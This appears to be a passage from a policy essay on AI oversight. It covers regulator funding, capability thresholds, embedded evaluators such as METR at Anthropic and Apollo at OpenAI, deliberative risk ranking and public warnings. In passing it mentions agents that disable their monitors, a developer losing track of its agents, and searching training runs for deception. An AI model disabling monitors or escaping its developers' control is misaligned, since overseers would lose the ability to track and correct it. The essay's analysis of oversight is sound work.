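Reports help oversight only if someone is paid to read them. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Its budget, now about $400 million a year, comes mainly from a fee on the audited companies rather than from Congress's annual spending bills, so inspections continue even when few voters are thinking about accounting.

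Such funding slows political attacks but doesn't stop them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve to protect it from these attacks, but in 2025 Congress cut the maximum it could draw by almost half, and the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of its staff. Fees could also make a regulator reluctant to act against the companies that pay them, and this problem would be worse in AI than in accounting. Thousands of companies pay for the accounting board, while a regulator of frontier models might get most of its income from three or four.

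Secure funding doesn't guarantee that officials will act. In the 1980s, American regulators let many insolvent savings banks stay open, hoping they would recover, and the losses grew. In 1991, Congress limited regulators' discretion to wait by requiring them to act when a bank's capital falls below set thresholds. Once its equity drops to 2% of its assets, they generally have 90 days to take it over.

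These rules have had mixed results. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office found that they had not prevented heavy losses in the financial crisis, because capital tends to fall only after a bank is in trouble. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised just before it collapsed in 2023. An AI threshold based on deaths or damage would have the same weakness. The EU uses an earlier signal and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The amount of computing is easy to check but a crude measure of danger, since developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount.

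Thresholds based on what models can do are more relevant and easier to dispute. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, the company called a factor above two plausible, although it thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If a legal duty began at two, a difference of 0.03 would decide whether it applied, and the company would have made the measurement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had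 already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

### Checking developers' own word

METR had found problems in the company's measurements before. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) pointed out that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no", and judged the evidence too weak to show that there was very little risk of Anthropic's model automating research and causing a catastrophe. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of newer evidence, including its own test results, so outside readers can evidently catch a bad argument even when its conclusion is right.

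In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving such access to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce described its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

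| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like" | An agreed scope | Selected models and alignment tests, with OpenAI deciding on further requests |
| What the company can remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models it uses only internally |
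| What the evaluator can still tell the public | Whether the company redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions limit its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another rule, under which Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way.

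Transluce cannot publish results about internal models, although the full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This restriction matters a good deal because a model can be dangerous before its developer releases it, and the public would learn nothing about that model from Transluce.

METR's first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In an earlier exercise with four developers, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, redactions had hidden almost nothing important to the conclusions. The difference may be because evaluators with deeper access see more secrets. Readers of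 the later report can't see the removed evidence, so they have to take METR's word rather than Anthropic's, which is progress provided METR is more impartial.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, which might disqualify them if they were accountants. Gyges wrote this a month before METR's team started work, but the point about authority still holds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

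Critics of OpenAI's programme object mainly that it is too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them over time.

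Money creates another conflict of interest. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, which is at least $400 million a year between them. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. By contrast, Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI.

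Good experimental evidence suggests that pooled funding works. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors reported a suspicious number of results just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed this system for a random half of 473 factories. Each of those factories was randomly assigned an auditor, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. Auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the payment. A pollution reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement that a model is safe. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many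 doubts about the science of AI safety tests, which better funding won't resolve.

### Ranking risks by deliberation

Somebody still has to decide which risks these inspectors and evaluators should examine first. Experts disagree, and polls record people's first reactions. Keith Florig, Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff and others at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method that gives ordinary people the facts about the risks before asking them to choose among them.

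The organisers first divide the subject into a manageable list of risks. They use research on risk perception to decide which qualities of those risks matter, and include control and scientific uncertainty as well as deaths. They then write a short summary sheet for each risk in the same format, with ranges where experts disagree. Each participant studies the sheets, ranks the risks by overall judgement, and says how much weight she gives to each quality. The organisers calculate the ranking those weights imply. If the two rankings differ, the participant thinks again and can change either. A small group then discusses the risks and produces a joint ranking, after which everyone privately gives a final one. The organisers report the disagreements along with the result.

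Here is how it might work for two near-term harms and two catastrophic risks, using invented numbers. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is worse. Ana puts 50% of her weight on harm that is already happening, 30% on unfairness, and 10% on each of the other two qualities. Ben puts 50% on expected deaths, 30% on irreversibility, and 10% on each of the others.

| | AI-enabled fraud | Biased hiring software | AI-assisted pathogen | Loss of control |
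|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm already happening | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfairness to victims | 40 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Expected deaths over 20 years | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 to 100 |
| Irreversibility | 20 | 30 | 90 | 100 |
| **Ana's total** | 64 | 63 | 41 | 36 to 44 |
| **Ben's total** | 20 | 25 | 75 | 48 to 88 |

Ana's total for fraud, for example, is 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 64. The range for loss of control reflects disagreement among experts, and better forecasts might narrow it. But with these numbers, forecasts could change only the order of the two catastrophic risks. Ana would still put fraud and hiring first and Ben would still put them last, because Ana and Ben disagree about what matters. A group that saw this would know to discuss unfairness and irreversibility instead of comparing forecasts.

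With real numbers, the sheets would be the hardest part. The 272 experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues gave most risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, whereas forecasters in a tournament cited in the study gave human extinction from AI about a 3% chance this century. These figures describe different outcomes, but a poorly written sheet could make them look contradictory. Whoever writes the sheets also has a lot of influence over the result.

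Most of the evidence that the method works comes from exercises about fictional places. In 2001 the Carnegie Mellon team reported that 218 professional risk managers, working individually and in groups, produced broadly similar rankings of the risks at a fictional school, even when they disagreed about which qualities mattered most. They agreed less about one set of risks. In a 2004 study by Henry Willis and colleagues, 23 lay people ranked ten hazards in a fictional county over three sessions. They agreed more at the end than at the start, and their overall judgements were reasonably consistent with the weights they gave to the hazards' qualities. They were also satisfied with the process and supported using it for real decisions.

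The sample of twenty-three people was small, and participants may have agreed more only because they had spent a day together. They also had no stake in the county. Real participants might include a man who has lost his job to AI or a woman who works for an AI company, and they might not agree at all. However, a few panels would cost less than a single evaluator's contract, and legislators would learn more even from a clear record of why people disagreed than from another poll.

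### What serves both kinds of risk

Some measures help with both familiar harms and more abstract risks, so it matters less which gets priority. People can use the same confidential channel to report a biased program or an agent that disabled its monitor. Legal protection for whistleblowers, records of what agents did, and a regulator's power to demand documents also help with both. Better computer security protects customers from fraud and makes dangerous models harder to steal.

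People with scarce skills are harder to share. An engineer who spends six months searching a training run for signs of deception can't test mortgage software during that time. OpenAI's first assessments concern the alignment of its models and the safeguards around them, not discrimination or job loss. Private companies pay for most of this work, so it takes no money directly from the agencies that enforce discrimination law, but it may raise the salaries those agencies have to match. A legislature could guard against this by giving each kind of work its own budget and staff, so that neither loses them to the other after a frightening headline. But a fixed division would also stop an agency from moving people quickly in a real emergency.

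Another reason for common measures is that the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study judged users and the general public the most vulnerable across the risks, but held developers and governments most responsible for acting. That mismatch exists whether the harm is a stolen pension or an escaped model, and in both cases oversight has to make the responsible party bear more of the consequences.

### Warnings that do not come true

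Officials will sometimes need the public's attention, if only to explain why they are spending money on something that hasn't happened. They can make a risk concrete by describing a real event and being exact about what it proves. The Hugging Face break-in proved that a leading developer could lose track of its agents, but not that those agents could have survived a serious attempt to shut them down. An official who mentions only the first point exaggerates the risk, even though that point is true.

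People seem to lose little trust in a source that admits uncertainty. In five experiments with over 5,000 people, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a range around a number reduced trust in the number and its source only slightly. Vague verbal statements that the number was uncertain reduced trust more. "Between 1% and 10% over the next ten years" is therefore probably a better warning than "scientists can't rule it out". The radon campaigns also suggest that a warning should come with something simple to do. Where people can do nothing, as with loss of control over AI, officials should say so rather than invent a task.

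Even accurate warnings will usually look wrong. Suppose an official warns of ten unrelated dangers and each really does have a 10% chance of happening. The chance that none of them happens is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

So about one in three perfectly calibrated officials would see none of their ten warnings come true. False alarms can lead to deaths. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. But tornado warnings are frequent enough for people to learn from them, and nobody knows whether a few failed predictions about AI would have the same effect.

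In 1976, American officials feared a deadly epidemic of swine flu after a soldier died at Fort Dix, New Jersey. The government vaccinated over 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme in December after reports linked the vaccine to a rare form of paralysis. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government, criticised officials for deciding in a single step to make the vaccine and give it to everyone, without settling what evidence would make them stop before vaccinating people, though they didn't blame them for taking the threat seriously. An official who warns about AI could avoid this mistake by announcing when she will review the warning and what would lead her to withdraw it.

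### Who should decide

Most of these remedies give power to people whom nobody elected. If companies prevail on issues that voters ignore, they could prevail most easily in a body designed to work without voters' attention. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. He found that the supervisors, who had legal powers that METR lacks, deferred too much to the banks. One employee told him that within three weeks of starting work, they had seen "capture" set in.

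In a survey in seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs with everyone else. This elite cared less about putting safety before innovation, though it preferred government to technology firms more strongly. Regulators come mostly from that group, so experts whom nobody can overrule might be more relaxed about AI than the public wants. People who debate risk usually worry about the opposite problem, that the public will force its panic on calm experts.

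Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules which match public preferences are more likely to win trust and compliance and to last, but they take this from earlier research and did not test it. Their results offer only limited support for public oversight. Proposals from government authorities beat proposals from technology firms by about three percentage points, a quarter of the gap between safety and innovation, and in Brazil people slightly preferred the firms. The survey didn't offer independent experts as a choice. Quinnipiac's question about "independent safety standards" comes closer. The large majority of Americans who supported such standards presumably didn't want politicians or companies to write them alone, though they may not have thought about who would.

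One reply to the democratic objection is to divide the work. Elected legislators would set the goals and thresholds after hearing from citizens' panels, and experts would only measure whether a company had crossed a threshold. This helps, but it doesn't fully separate political decisions from technical ones. The dispute over whether Anthropic's research had sped up by a factor of two was about measurement, and a good deal could depend on the answer.

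Another reply is that the alternative is hardly democratic. Without independent inspectors, executives decide whether a model is safe, so capture is complete from the start. Nobody elected these executives either, and most Americans distrust them. But this argument supports inspectors only if they remain independent, so the terms of their contracts matter. Random assignment and pooled payment would help, as would a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job at a company she has assessed. OpenAI's protocols include rules on waiting periods and conflicts of interest, but OpenAI wrote those rules and can change them.

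An open consultation on a technical subject mainly reaches people who already work on it, which limits its value as a safeguard. EU food law calls for "an open and participatory dialogue with all interested parties" about risk. When the European Food Safety Authority asked for comments on the draft of the study by Maxim and colleagues, 27 parties responded, and their comments improved the study. Panels chosen by lot, as in jury service, would include people who had never heard of the subject.

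Defenders of independent experts often point to central banks, which set interest rates without asking voters. Voters can still judge a central bank's work by monthly inflation figures. No such figure would show whether an AI regulator had prevented a catastrophe or had just been lucky. Legislators would have to judge the regulator by things they can check, such as how many inspections it made, whether it acted when a company crossed a threshold, and whether it published its staff's disagreements.
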